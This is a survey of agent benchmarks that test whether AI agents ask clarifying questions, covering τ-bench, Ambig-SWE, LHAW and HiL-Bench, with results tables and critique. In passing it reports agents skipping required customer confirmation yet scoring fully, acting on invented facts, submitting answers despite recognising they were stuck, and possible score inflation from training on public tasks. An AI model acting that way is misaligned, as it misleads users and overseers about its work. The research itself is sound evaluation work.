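Assistant-style benchmarks like τ-bench and ThinkingBox require agents to ask for the details a job needs. They are good evidence that an agent can collect those details and act on them, but much weaker evidence about whether it would choose to ask when its role didn't tell it to.

τ-bench's policies require many of the questions its agents ask. Under the retail policy, the agent must identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already given a user ID. Before changing an order, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. The airline policy prescribes particular questions, such as whether the customer wants travel insurance. An agent that asks all of these is following instructions, and it might behave quite differently if given a vague request and no list of questions.

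Guessing is also unusually difficult in these jobs, because a tool that changes a booking needs a booking reference, and an invented one produces an error. Weaker agents guess anyway. GPT-3.5-turbo made about two tool calls per retail task with IDs that didn't exist, while GPT-4o made about one for every two tasks. The error alerts the agent to its mistake while the customer can still answer a question. An agent that sends a report to the wrong one of two real mailing lists gets no error.

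Asking questions has almost no downside for the agent, because the customer is always present and replies at once. ThinkingBox's customer is also told to be patient and to repeat information if the agent asks again. Neither benchmark deducts points for questions, although τ-bench limits the agent to 30 actions and ThinkingBox limits the customer to ten replies. Pu and colleagues study long tasks, which they contrast with conversations like these, where people expect questions. An agent that asks freely in a customer-service chat could still work for hours on a doubtful assumption in a long task.

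The scores are an even weaker measure of whether an agent asks for permission. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can process a return without the customer's confirmation, which breaks the policy, and still get full marks because the database ends up the same. The simulated customer can also be too easily satisfied. In one retail task, it wanted a less bright lamp but approved the agent's unsuitable recommendation without checking the features. Asking for confirmation affects the result when the customer would say no. In an airline example, the agent explains that it can't change a basic economy ticket and offers to cancel it and book another flight. The customer decides only to cancel, so if the agent had gone ahead without asking, it would have bought an unwanted ticket.

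Researchers can also classify a failure to ask a question as another kind of error. One customer wanted to exchange "a couple of items". The shop allows one exchange per order, and its policy tells agents to remind customers to confirm that they have listed everything. GPT-4o exchanged the first item immediately, so it could not exchange the second. Yao and colleagues class this as a wrong decision, a category that made up a quarter of the 36 GPT-4o failures they analysed. The remaining failures involved wrong details in tool calls, wrong information for the customer, or requests that the agent only partly completed. These categories don't show how many of the 36 runs would have succeeded if the agent had asked one more question.

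In one experiment, Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% in the shop, but from 33.2% to 10.8% at the airline, where the rules are harder to guess. The experiment measured success rather than questions, and the description of the exchange tool still included an instruction to get the customer's confirmation, so the results don't show whether agents ask without being told to.

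ThinkingBox's records roughly show how much agents involve the customer. To check the customer's honesty, Li and colleagues took 1,000 conversations from each of 15 sets of runs, using only task attempts in which at least one agent had drawn a reply from the customer. Even so, the customer said nothing after the opening request in 5,843 of the 15,000 conversations (39%).

The three highest-scoring models in this sample, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-sol, received the fewest replies from the customer, between 512 and 594 each in 1,000 conversations. GLM-5.1 received 2,762 and passed half as many runs as Opus 5. Stronger agents may find more of what they need in the records, or ask for everything in one message. Some replies are only thanks, so the count overstates the number of questions. Still, the pattern suggests that a high score on such a benchmark is not good evidence that an agent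 often asks questions.

### Harder users and scores for what the agent learns

Other benchmarks are designed to make asking matter more. In *UserBench* (2025), simulated users start with a vague request and reveal their preferences gradually, often by implication. For example, a traveller who needs an early flight might mention only a lunch appointment in the destination city. In ThinkingBox, by contrast, the customer states the fact as soon as the agent asks for it, so the agent has little need to interpret hints. *UserBench* also counts the preferences the agent uncovers, which distinguishes an agent that finds out what the user wants from one that happens to pick a suitable flight. Used alone, this count would favour agents that question users at length.

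CAR-bench adds tasks with ambiguous requests, which give the agent a good reason to ask, and tasks in which the agent lacks a tool it needs. No reply from the user can supply a missing tool, so the agent should admit that it can't do what the user wants. Including both kinds of task makes it harder to do well simply by asking more. ThinkingBox instead removed tasks with ambiguous goals so that each remaining task would have a single correct result.

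Another approach is to make the customer less helpful. ThinkingBox's customer is not designed to misremember facts, change its mind or lose patience. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) adds uncooperative behaviour to an ordinary simulated user, and its developers have applied it to τ-bench. An agent may have to ask such a user more than once to get a usable answer.

However, changing the model that plays the user makes scores harder to compare. Steel.dev, which collects published τ-bench results, warns that the choice of simulated user can change an agent's score. One older entry gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an overall score of 62.9% with GPT-5.2 playing the customer. In the original experiments, GPT-4o averaged 48.2% with GPT-4 playing the customer. The gap reflects a change of both agent and customer.

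Sierra, the company that developed τ-bench, has proposed scoring the conversation too. In its account of τ²-bench, a successor in which the customer can also act, it suggests rewarding agents for completing tasks smoothly, politely and efficiently. A reward for efficiency would discourage needless questions. Researchers would also need a record of what was missing from each request, like HiL-Bench's list of blockers, to identify necessary questions that an agent failed to ask.

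## Experiments that remove information from tasks agents can solve

Researchers take a task that agents can already solve from complete instructions and delete a detail or make it vague, so they know exactly what the request lacks. An agent then attempts the task under three conditions: with full information, with the detail missing and nobody to ask, and with the detail missing and a simulated user who knows it.

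Suppose an agent passes 90% of the tasks with full information, 50% with details missing, and 70% with details missing but a user it can ask. Removing the details lowered the pass rate by 40 points, and letting the agent ask raised it by 20. Because the tools and the final tests are the same throughout, the researchers can attribute the 40-point drop to the missing details. This only works if the agent can do the task with full information, since otherwise it fails either way. The remaining 20-point loss is harder to explain, because the agent may not have noticed that a detail was missing, may have asked the wrong question, or may have misused the answer.

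### GitHub issues cut down to summaries

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separately measures whether agents notice missing information, ask for it and use the answer. The study, which first appeared in 2025 as *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, uses the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o summarized each issue, with instructions to convey the general problem but omit enough detail that a coding agent couldn't solve it. One summary describes a method that breaks when given bytes in Python 3, although a related method accepts them. It doesn't name the failing method, Header.fromstring. On average, the summaries kept only 8.5% of the specific entities in the original issues, so they are much vaguer than most real bug reports.

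GPT-4o also plays the user, who has the original issue, the developers' comments on it, and the locations of the files that need changing. In the full-information condition, the agent gets the issue and the comments but not the file locations. An agent that asks can therefore learn the file locations, which the agent with full information has to find for itself. Giving the full-information agent the comments also makes the measured loss larger than if the researchers had only shortened the issue.

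To test whether agents notice missing information, the researchers gave them complete and summarized issues at random and recorded whether they asked anything in the first three turns. When the prompt didn't mention questions, agents almost never asked. The researchers then tried three prompts. The neutral one told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one told it to check carefully for missing information before starting, and the strong one told it that its success depended on having all the relevant details. Each cell in the table shows the ask rate on summarized issues, followed by the rate on complete ones.

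| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Llama's ask rate rose from under half to over 90%, but it asked about complete issues as often as vague ones, so the prompt did not make it better at noticing gaps. DeepSeek-v2 asked less as the encouragement grew, and Qwen never asked. Only Claude Sonnet 4 responded to the strong prompt by asking more questions about vague issues and fewer about complete ones. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the results still show that an ask rate is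 hard to interpret without the wording of the prompt.

### What the agents asked and how they used the answers

For the other two steps, the researchers required the agent to ask questions. They told it in the prompt that the user had held back helpful details, and that it should ask specific questions in no more than three exchanges. Qwen still tended to skip the questions, so the researchers added a phase in which it could only write questions.

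The researchers measured what each agent learned by converting two texts into vectors, the summary and everything the agent knew after asking questions, and calculating the distance between them. Qwen learned the most by this measure (0.179) and asked 6.0 questions per task. Claude Sonnet 4 learned almost as much (0.171) from 4.0 questions. The Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there, while Qwen and DeepSeek asked immediately, sometimes about details they could have read in the code. Llama asked 2.6 questions and learned the least (0.101). In one case it asked about known workarounds, which the user had no information about. The distance gives every new fact the same weight, whether it is a useless detail or the name of the failing method.

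Agents that learned about the same amount didn't do equally well. Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had nearly identical distances, but Haiku resolved 26.8% of the issues and Sonnet 39.6%. Haiku's success rate was 74% higher in relative terms than without a user, the figure Vijayvargiya and colleagues give in their abstract. It was also about 80% of Haiku's rate with full information, so Haiku resolved roughly 15% of the issues alone, 27% with a user, and 33% with full information.

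Sonnet 3.5 also reached about 80% of its full-information score, while DeepSeek-v2 reached 59% and Llama 54%. All six models did significantly better with a user than without one, and significantly better again with full information. The ratios for the weaker models are not very informative. Llama resolved only about 5% of issues with a user, which implies about 9% with full information, so the summaries did not cause most of its failures.

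Sonnet 3.5 resolved 60% of the issues where it asked for and learned the file locations, compared with 38% of the rest. Vijayvargiya and colleagues take this as evidence that knowing the locations helps. It probably does, but the agent chose when to ask, so the two groups of issues may also differ in difficulty.

A summary removes many details at once, so it can't show which ones mattered. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) sorted the contents of each issue into six categories, such as error information, expected behaviour and implementation details. They then had GPT-5 rewrite the issues with one to three categories missing. Across 700 rewritten issues, the success rate of an agent using the open model Seed OSS 36B fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

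The researchers used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the factors that went into it, to estimate how strongly each category was associated with success. Error information scored highest at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098 and expected behaviour at 0.057, possibly because an error message often names the file where the program broke, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. The margins of error overlap, so the order is only suggestive. If it holds up, an agent that can ask only one question about a vague bug report should usually ask for the error message rather than what the user wants to happen.

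### How LHAW removes details and sorts the results

LHAW, which Pu and colleagues at Scale AI released in February 2026, applies the design to more kinds of work. Of its 285 shortened tasks, or variants, 100 come from MCP-Atlas, which tests whether agents can choose and use tools on real servers, and 100 come from SWE-Bench Pro. The other 85 come from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company where agents do jobs such as payroll.

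LHAW first selects tasks that agents can do. Deng and colleagues reported that the best model in their original SWE-Bench Pro experiments solved 43.6% of the tasks, even with detailed requirements in the prompt. LHAW keeps only tasks that each of three reference models had solved at least once. Complete successes in TheAgentCompany were too rare for this rule, so LHAW accepts tasks from it on which the models averaged at least half of the partial credit.

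A language model then divides each task's instructions into pieces of information of four kinds:

- **Goal:** what to produce. "Write the summary" doesn't say for whom or how long.
- **Constraint:** rules and thresholds. "List top customers" doesn't say whether to rank them by revenue or by number of orders.
- **Input:** where to get the data. "Use the latest dataset" doesn't say which one, or where it is.
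- **Context:** background knowledge. The paper's example is "Send the report to the team", which leaves out which team and whether to use email or chat.

The model gives each piece a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how much damage a wrong value would do, and another for how easily an agent could guess the right one. The priority for removal is damage × (1 − guessability). For example, the required name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the agent has no way to discover it. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. LHAW then deletes one or two pieces.

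These scores are only predictions, so the researchers also ran agents several times on each variant without a user. They called a variant outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded but the runs ended differently, and benign if the agent reliably succeeded anyway. This deals with the objection that agents can fill some gaps by looking around. Variants where they can do so reliably are classed as benign, since a question would be unnecessary.

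Some deletions create a new task instead of an incomplete one. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that lists every user has fulfilled the new request. When all runs reached the same unsuccessful result, a language model judged whether they had completed the reworded task. If they had, the researchers discarded the variant. Of the 233 candidates in TheAgentCompany, 18 were new tasks of this kind, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent and 15 were benign.

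### LHAW's main results

The table gives pass@3 scores (at least one success in three runs). The ask rate is for runs with a user. All these models came out in late 2025, and their developers have since released several newer ones.

| Benchmark | Model | Full information | Detail missing | Detail missing, with user | Ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
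| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 62% | 34% | 40% | 87% |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 29% | 35% | 79% |
| TheAgentCompany | Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
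| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

Removing information lowered Opus 4.5's score on MCP-Atlas by 53 points, and asking questions recovered 31 of them. Most of the recovery came from outcome-critical variants, where its score rose from 14% to 70%. On benign variants, its score rose only from 90% to 100%.

The overall loss depends on how many variants of each type the researchers chose. MCP-Atlas has 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign variants, while SWE-Bench Pro has 31, 34 and 35. If the MCP-Atlas variants had the same proportions as SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.5 would score about 61% without a user instead of 47%. So the 53-point loss is not an estimate of how much agents lose on incomplete requests in general, and the results for each variant type are more informative than the average.

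The models differed more sharply on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs, and its score rose from 69% to 91% when a user was available, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%. Sonnet scored higher than GPT-5.2 without help, and solved 45% of the outcome-critical variants on its own. It solved only 48% of them when a user could supply the missing detail, although it had solved 96% of the complete versions of those tasks. Sonnet asked in 73% of its runs on MCP-Atlas, so it was not generally reluctant to ask. It may have treated a gap in a programming task as something to work out from the code.

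GPT-5.2's 91% is above the 88% it scored with full information, but this doesn't mean that a vague request and an answer are better than complete instructions. A task was included only if GPT-5.2 had solved the complete version at least once, so its score of only 88% on those versions suggests that results vary a good deal from one set of runs to another. Without a user, GPT-5.2 failed all 31 outcome-critical variants and passed the other 69, which matches the labels exactly. This would happen if its own runs had determined the labels, in which case some of its later improvement would be luck. Luck probably doesn't explain most of it, because GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 71% on the outcome-critical variants, close to its 72% on the complete versions.

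In TheAgentCompany, questions helped much less. GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of its runs and gained only 6.5 points. Agents often fail these tasks even with complete instructions, so an answer removes only one of several obstacles. The comparison is also less exact because the 85 variants come from only 13 tasks, so a few difficult tasks can affect the average a lot.

### Faults in the questions

According to Pu and colleagues' summary of the project, a language model looked for seven kinds of fault in the MCP-Atlas runs where an agent had asked a question. The table lists four of the faults and the share of these runs that had each one.

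| Model | Poorly formed question | Wrong target | Too many questions | Too few questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 39% | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 46% | 22% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 47% | 38% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52% | 36% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45% | 35% | 8% | 31% |

The figures for poorly formed questions overstate the problem. The most common fault was putting several questions in one message, which was counted as a fault because a user may find it hard to answer them all. But many people would rather get two questions in one message than be interrupted twice. The simulated user also has instructions for handling such messages, so combining questions needn't lose any information.

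Questions about the wrong thing are a more serious problem. Averaged over the models, agents asked about the wrong thing in 41% of all runs with questions and 58% of those that failed. They asked too little in 26% and 48%, respectively. Pu and colleagues conclude that the quality of questions limits how much agents recover. This is reasonable, but harder tasks may cause both bad questions and failure. The labels also come from a model whose instructions define asking too little partly by how much of the missing information the agent recovered. A better test would give the same agent good questions to ask and count how many of the failed tasks it then completed.

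### When the missing detail arrives

The answer to a good question can be useless if it comes late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* takes 84 LHAW variants and fixes when the agent receives the missing detail, instead of letting it choose when to ask. A user message supplies the detail after the agent has taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions it normally needs with complete instructions.

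On MCP-Atlas, timing mattered most when the goal was missing. The agents' pass@3 was 80% with full information and 40% without the goal. It was 78% when the goal arrived at the 10% point and 50% at the 30% point, but by the 70% point the message no longer helped (39%). When an input such as a data source was missing, the score was 33% with no message, 46% with the earliest message and 36% with a message at the halfway point. The paper describes inputs as useful until halfway through, but the 3-point difference between a halfway message and no message is very small for an experiment of this size.

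The paper also says that any kind of detail does more harm than good if it arrives after the midpoint, but its results include an exception. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that received a missing constraint at the 90% point still scored 68%, compared with 56% for agents that never received it. An agent can often add a rule to a nearly finished program, even though it can't turn a finished report into a different one.

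Agents asked late when they could choose the timing. In 100 sessions each on tasks from TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Sonnet in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On LHAW's tasks from the same benchmark, their ask rates were 87%, 79% and 32%. LHAW's warning that information may be missing probably explains part of the difference, though the two experiments also used different selections of tasks. Sonnet also asked less on MCP-Atlas when its instructions described the user as busy.

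### Removed details and real omissions

When people leave something out of a request, they may not care about it. One of LHAW's tasks asks for a spreadsheet with sky-blue headers and gives the colour code #87CEEB. The shortened version tells the agent to change the background colour of the headers. A real user who wrote that might accept any pleasant colour, but an agent that picks green without asking fails because the test still requires the original colour. This makes questions look more valuable than they would be for users who have no preference.

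LHAW deletes details from tasks, which may make missing information easier for agents to notice than it is in real requests. In a trial with Gemini 3 Flash on TheAgentCompany, pass@3 was 29.6% when details were deleted and 19.2% when they were replaced with vague phrases such as "the file". Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent may notice a missing detail but confidently assume what a vague phrase means. People often write vague phrases, but the 285 released variants use only deletion. LHAW also leaves out requests that are ambiguous rather than incomplete.

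Some real requests contain as little information as the artificial ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues quote an issue from the mathematics library SymPy that says little more than that ASCII printing for singularity functions "is needed". These experiments do not show how often people give agents such requests.

### Later versions of the design

Several 2026 studies change what the user does. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) replaces each SWE-bench Verified issue with a short opening message and lets the agent, at any point, message a simulated user who has the full text. In Matsnev's experiments, the agent gets the whole original goal as soon as it flags an incomplete task as ambiguous. Matsnev's setup measures whether the agent notices a gap, but a vague question gets as much help as a precise one.

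*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) also answers any question about a missing requirement with the full task, and any other question with an empty reply. Some of the paper's altered tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, omit the rule for which box to put an object in. In the failures the researchers inspected, agents never asked for the rule and chose a different box than they had with the full task.

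Raghavendra and colleagues had the user reveal requirements step by step and comment on the code, which roughly halved the strongest models' success rates. When agents failed, they had often learned most of what the user wanted but then introduced bugs, forgot earlier requirements, or broke working code while responding to feedback. Failure to get information from the user was rarely the only cause. The drop in success therefore reflects the difficulty of a long collaboration as well as the missing details. Similarly, *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that answers to their questions would help agents finish their tasks but do little to stop them from breaking constraints.

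Changing the harness can improve results without a new model. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) reports that a group of agents dividing the work solved more of the incomplete tasks than a single agent, which solved 61.2%. The group asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complicated ones.

The most recent models in these experiments appear in *CONTRA* (October 2026), which studied coding agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. Its own method generates a wide range of questions, then keeps those whose answers would change what the agent does. With a limit of five questions, this method best balanced asking necessary questions against avoiding needless ones for all four models. It also did better than two other harnesses, Claude Code and OpenHands, running the same model. The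 newer models could evidently find more of the necessary questions than they asked when they decided for themselves whether to ask.

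## Experiments in which only a question leads to the right answer

When researchers delete a detail from a task, an agent can sometimes work it out or guess it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did on many of LHAW's programming tasks. A stricter design tries to prevent both. Only the simulated user has the missing detail, which appears in no file or web page and has too many possible values for guessing to work, so an agent that passes has almost certainly asked.

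### How HiL-Bench rules out searching and luck

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which Scale AI released in April 2026, has 300 tasks. Half come from SWE-Bench Pro and half from BIRD, a collection of questions that an agent answers by writing SQL database queries. The tasks contain 1,131 blockers, an average of 3.8 each. In 42% of the blockers, information is missing, as when a question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without giving a time limit. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request to include "countries in the Middle East", a region that people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, as when a question asks about schools in northern California and then names schools in the south.

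Each blocker must have one exact answer, such as a colour code or a timeout in milliseconds. Annotators can't use values that an experienced programmer would try first, such as three retries or port 8080. The answer to one blocker must not reveal the answer to another, so the agent needs a separate question for each. The team also collapsed the version history of each software project so that the agent couldn't look up the original code there.

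A task must then pass two automatic checks to stay in. Without the ask tool, the reference models must pass the task no more than 5% of the time, which shows that they can't find or guess the answers. With all the answers in the prompt, at least one model must pass at least 85% of the time, which shows that the task isn't too hard.

Agents discover most of the blockers only after they start work. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and the ask tool but no access to the database, and it resolved 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it had access. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because the agent can often see both halves in the question itself. The need to discover blockers during the work makes HiL-Bench harder than a test in which an agent can read the request and ask about everything unclear before starting.

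The ask tool's strict gatekeeper, a Llama model, also gives at most one answer per question. An agent that asks about two gaps in one message has to ask again to fill the second, whereas a colleague would normally answer both. When the researchers compared the gatekeeper's decisions with those of human annotators, they found that it had rejected about 9% of the questions the annotators considered relevant. The researchers then added more accepted phrasings for the tasks where it did worst.

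### The results in spring 2026

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a short summary that Scale published with the benchmark, reports best results of 38% on database tasks and 12% on software tasks when agents had to decide for themselves whether to ask. A later version of the paper revises these to 39% and 9%, both for Claude Opus 4.6, and the table gives the revised figures. Pass rates are pass@3, "blockers resolved" is blocker recall, and "on target" is question precision.

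| Task type | Model | Passed, full information | Passed, with ask tool | Blockers resolved | Questions on target | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3 Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 1.0 |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 1.7 |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 6.6 |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 4.5 |
| Software | GPT-5.3 Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 1.5 |
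| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 1.8 |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 2.7 |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 4.7 |

The two GPT models averaged fewer than two questions per task. Tasks have almost four blockers on average, and each question can resolve only one, so these models could rarely have finished a task, however good their questions were. Three of the four models also failed about a third of the software tasks even with full information, so poor judgment about asking doesn't explain the whole gap on that half of the benchmark.

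The pass rates exaggerate how badly the agents asked, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. Suppose a task has four blockers and the agent has a 61% chance of resolving each one, independently of the others. It would resolve all four in 14% of runs, and would have a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three runs, which is close to Opus 4.6's 39% on database tasks. If its chance per blocker rose to 85%, the 36% would rise to 89%, so a moderate improvement in asking can greatly improve the score.

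The independence assumption is rough. It predicts a pass rate of under 1% for GPT-5.4 on database tasks, but the actual rate was 17%, probably because the model asked several good questions on some tasks and none on others.

### How the GPT, Claude and Gemini models failed

Elfeki and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs, and they describe a different pattern for each family of models. The GPT models acted confidently on wrong assumptions. When GPT-5.4 had to find "mentorship badges", it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another run, the agent wrote a query using a column called "economic_resilience", even though the business notes stated that this column did not exist in the live database. Giving these models a tool for asking questions changed little, because they seldom detected missing information.

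Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more than the other models but often didn't act on what it noticed. It explored at length, using two to five times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as the others, yet in many failed runs it never ran the query the task required. According to the summary, Claude recognized that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment" failures, which are runs where a model pursues the wrong goal or invents facts.

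That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it describes nine of 20 failures on database tasks in runs where Claude had no tool for asking questions. With the tool, the count was 8 of 20, compared with 12 of 34 for GPT-5.3 Codex and 11 of 35 for Gemini. However, Claude was the only model in the study that said outright that a task was impossible.

Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on database tasks, and about two thirds of them missed. The tool still helped it. Gemini never made the decisive call in 28 of its 50 classified tool-use failures without the tool, and in only 3 of 17 with it. The number of wrong calls in the sample also fell, from 19 to 14. Their share of the failures, which the paper emphasizes, rose from 38% to 82% because the other kind of failure had nearly disappeared.

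These patterns are clearest on database tasks. The paper describes them as stable traits across both kinds of task, but according to its appendix, the models' failures look much more alike on software tasks. The patterns were also observed in models from early 2026, and the next GPT model behaved differently. GPT-5.5 resolved 53% of all blockers, twice GPT-5.4's share, while the proportion of its questions that were on target was the same as GPT-5.4's, also 53%.

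### The leaderboard in December 2026

By December 2026, Scale's leaderboard for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* had 41 entries, and scores near the top were about three times the best spring result. Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. The margins of error were more than 4 points, so the order of these three is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.32 and Gemini 4 Argon 62.00.

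The leaderboard doesn't label its scores, but they are almost certainly pass@3. Scale uses two scores for this benchmark, pass@3 and Ask-F1, and only pass@3 counts tasks. Nearly all the scores on the leaderboard correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300. Muse Wonder's 79.67%, for example, is 239 tasks. The margins of error also match the usual 95% interval for a share of 300 tasks, except for three entries whose wider margins fit the 200 tasks that Scale has made public.

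The scores of some older models have changed too. Scale's description of the benchmark still gives a pass rate of 24% for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, but the leaderboard beside it shows 38.33%. The table compares the combined results in the later version of the paper with those from December, for every model that clearly appears in both.

| Model | Blockers resolved, spring | Passed, spring | Passed, December |
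|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 29% | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 27% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 24% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 20% | 35.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29% | 15% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 9% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 18% | 4% | 4.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 12% | 7% | 6.3% |

Four models gained 11 to 15 points, too much to be luck, and the other four hardly moved. Scale must have rerun or rescored at least some of the older models, though it doesn't say so in its description. The four that gained are the four that had resolved about half of the blockers in spring. This pattern fits a change that made questions more productive, such as a gatekeeper that accepts more phrasings or a larger allowance of steps. Easier tasks or answers leaked into the files should also have helped the models that seldom ask. Because a model passes only if it resolves every blocker, even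 a small increase in how often questions succeed would raise the scores of models that were already asking a lot.

The rise since spring is therefore more fairly measured within the December leaderboard, where it is 39 points, still a very large gain. Comparing Fable 5.2's 77% with Opus 4.6's 24% in the paper overstates the rise, at 53 points.

### Why the scores rose

Better programming can explain only a small part of those 39 points. Opus 4.6 passed about 80% of the tasks with full information and 38% when it had to ask, so its pass rate fell by just over half. A model that passed every task with full information, but whose pass rate fell by the same proportion, would pass about 48% when it had to ask. The rest of the gain has to come from getting the missing answers, either from the simulated user or from somewhere else.

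One explanation is that newer models are better at judging when they need help. The best evidence for this is that GPT-5.5 resolved twice the share of blockers that GPT-5.4 did, with no loss of precision. There is no such evidence for the models at the top of the December leaderboard, which ranks agents by pass@3 regardless of how many questions they ask. Every HiL-Bench task also has at least three blockers, so an agent that habitually asks about anything doubtful would do well here but might be a nuisance on ordinary tasks, where often nothing is missing. Ask-F1 scores for the new models would show whether their questions are well targeted, and adding tasks with no missing information would show whether they ask only when they need to.

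Developers may also have trained their models on tasks like these. When Scale trained a small open model this way, the model improved, and the gains carried over between database and software tasks. Such training would make models better at asking, at least about the kinds of gaps that HiL-Bench's annotators create. Training on the benchmark itself could raise scores without making models better at asking. A model that had memorized all 200 public tasks and passed 40% of the 100 private ones would score 80%, about the same as Muse Wonder. Nothing suggests that any developer did this, but the leaderboard doesn't list separate scores for the private tasks, which would be the obvious way to rule it out.

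Newer models may also remember the original software projects, as GPT-5.2 remembered Django. The annotators' rule that an answer exists only in the user's list applies to the files the agent can open, not to what a model remembers, and the checks against guessing used models from early 2026. Running the December models without the ask tool would show whether they still pass fewer than 5% of the tasks.

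HiL-Bench's prompt tells every agent that a knowledgeable human collaborator is available, and to use the tool for asking them when it needs information it can't work out from its surroundings. All the models in Scale's standard harness get the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain why one scores higher than another, unless newer models follow such instructions more faithfully. But a high score doesn't show whether an agent would ask without the instruction.

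*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much results depend on the instructions and the harness. It ran HiL-Bench tasks in products that programmers use. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 passed 7% of the tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7 passed 3%. Both products have a built-in function for asking the user questions, but the agents seldom used it. In some cases this was because the harness discourages or prevents questions once the agent has moved from planning to writing code.

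The researchers then added an extra ask tool, detailed guidance on when to ask, and firmer instructions. Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. Telling Codex that it "MUST ask" and would fail otherwise helped it most, raising its average from 0.5 questions to 4.7. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from existing code. Both remained well below what they could do with full information.

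GPT-5.5 scored from 7% to 53% on these tasks depending on the software and instructions around it, and that 46-point range is wider than the 39-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2. The December scores are good evidence that the newest agents can get what they need from a person when the prompt tells them that someone is available and that they should ask, but weak evidence of how the same models behave in a product whose default instructions discourage questions.

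### InteractComp and the popular wrong answer

Another way to make a clarifying question necessary in web research is to describe something obscure in terms that also fit something famous. *INTERACTCOMP* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 questions like this, about two thirds in English and the rest in Chinese. Each describes a little-known target using only the features it shares with a popular look-alike. The researchers gave the features that set the target apart to a simulated user.

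One question describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a fast projectile while the other side spreads out to intercept it. The answer is Hornussen, though most people would say baseball. In Hornussen, a player whips a plastic puck down a field about 300 metres long and defenders swing wooden boards to stop it. The simulated user knows about the puck and the boards, but can reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The agent isn't allowed to ask whether a particular answer is right. It has to think of asking whether the projectile is a ball to reach Hornussen.

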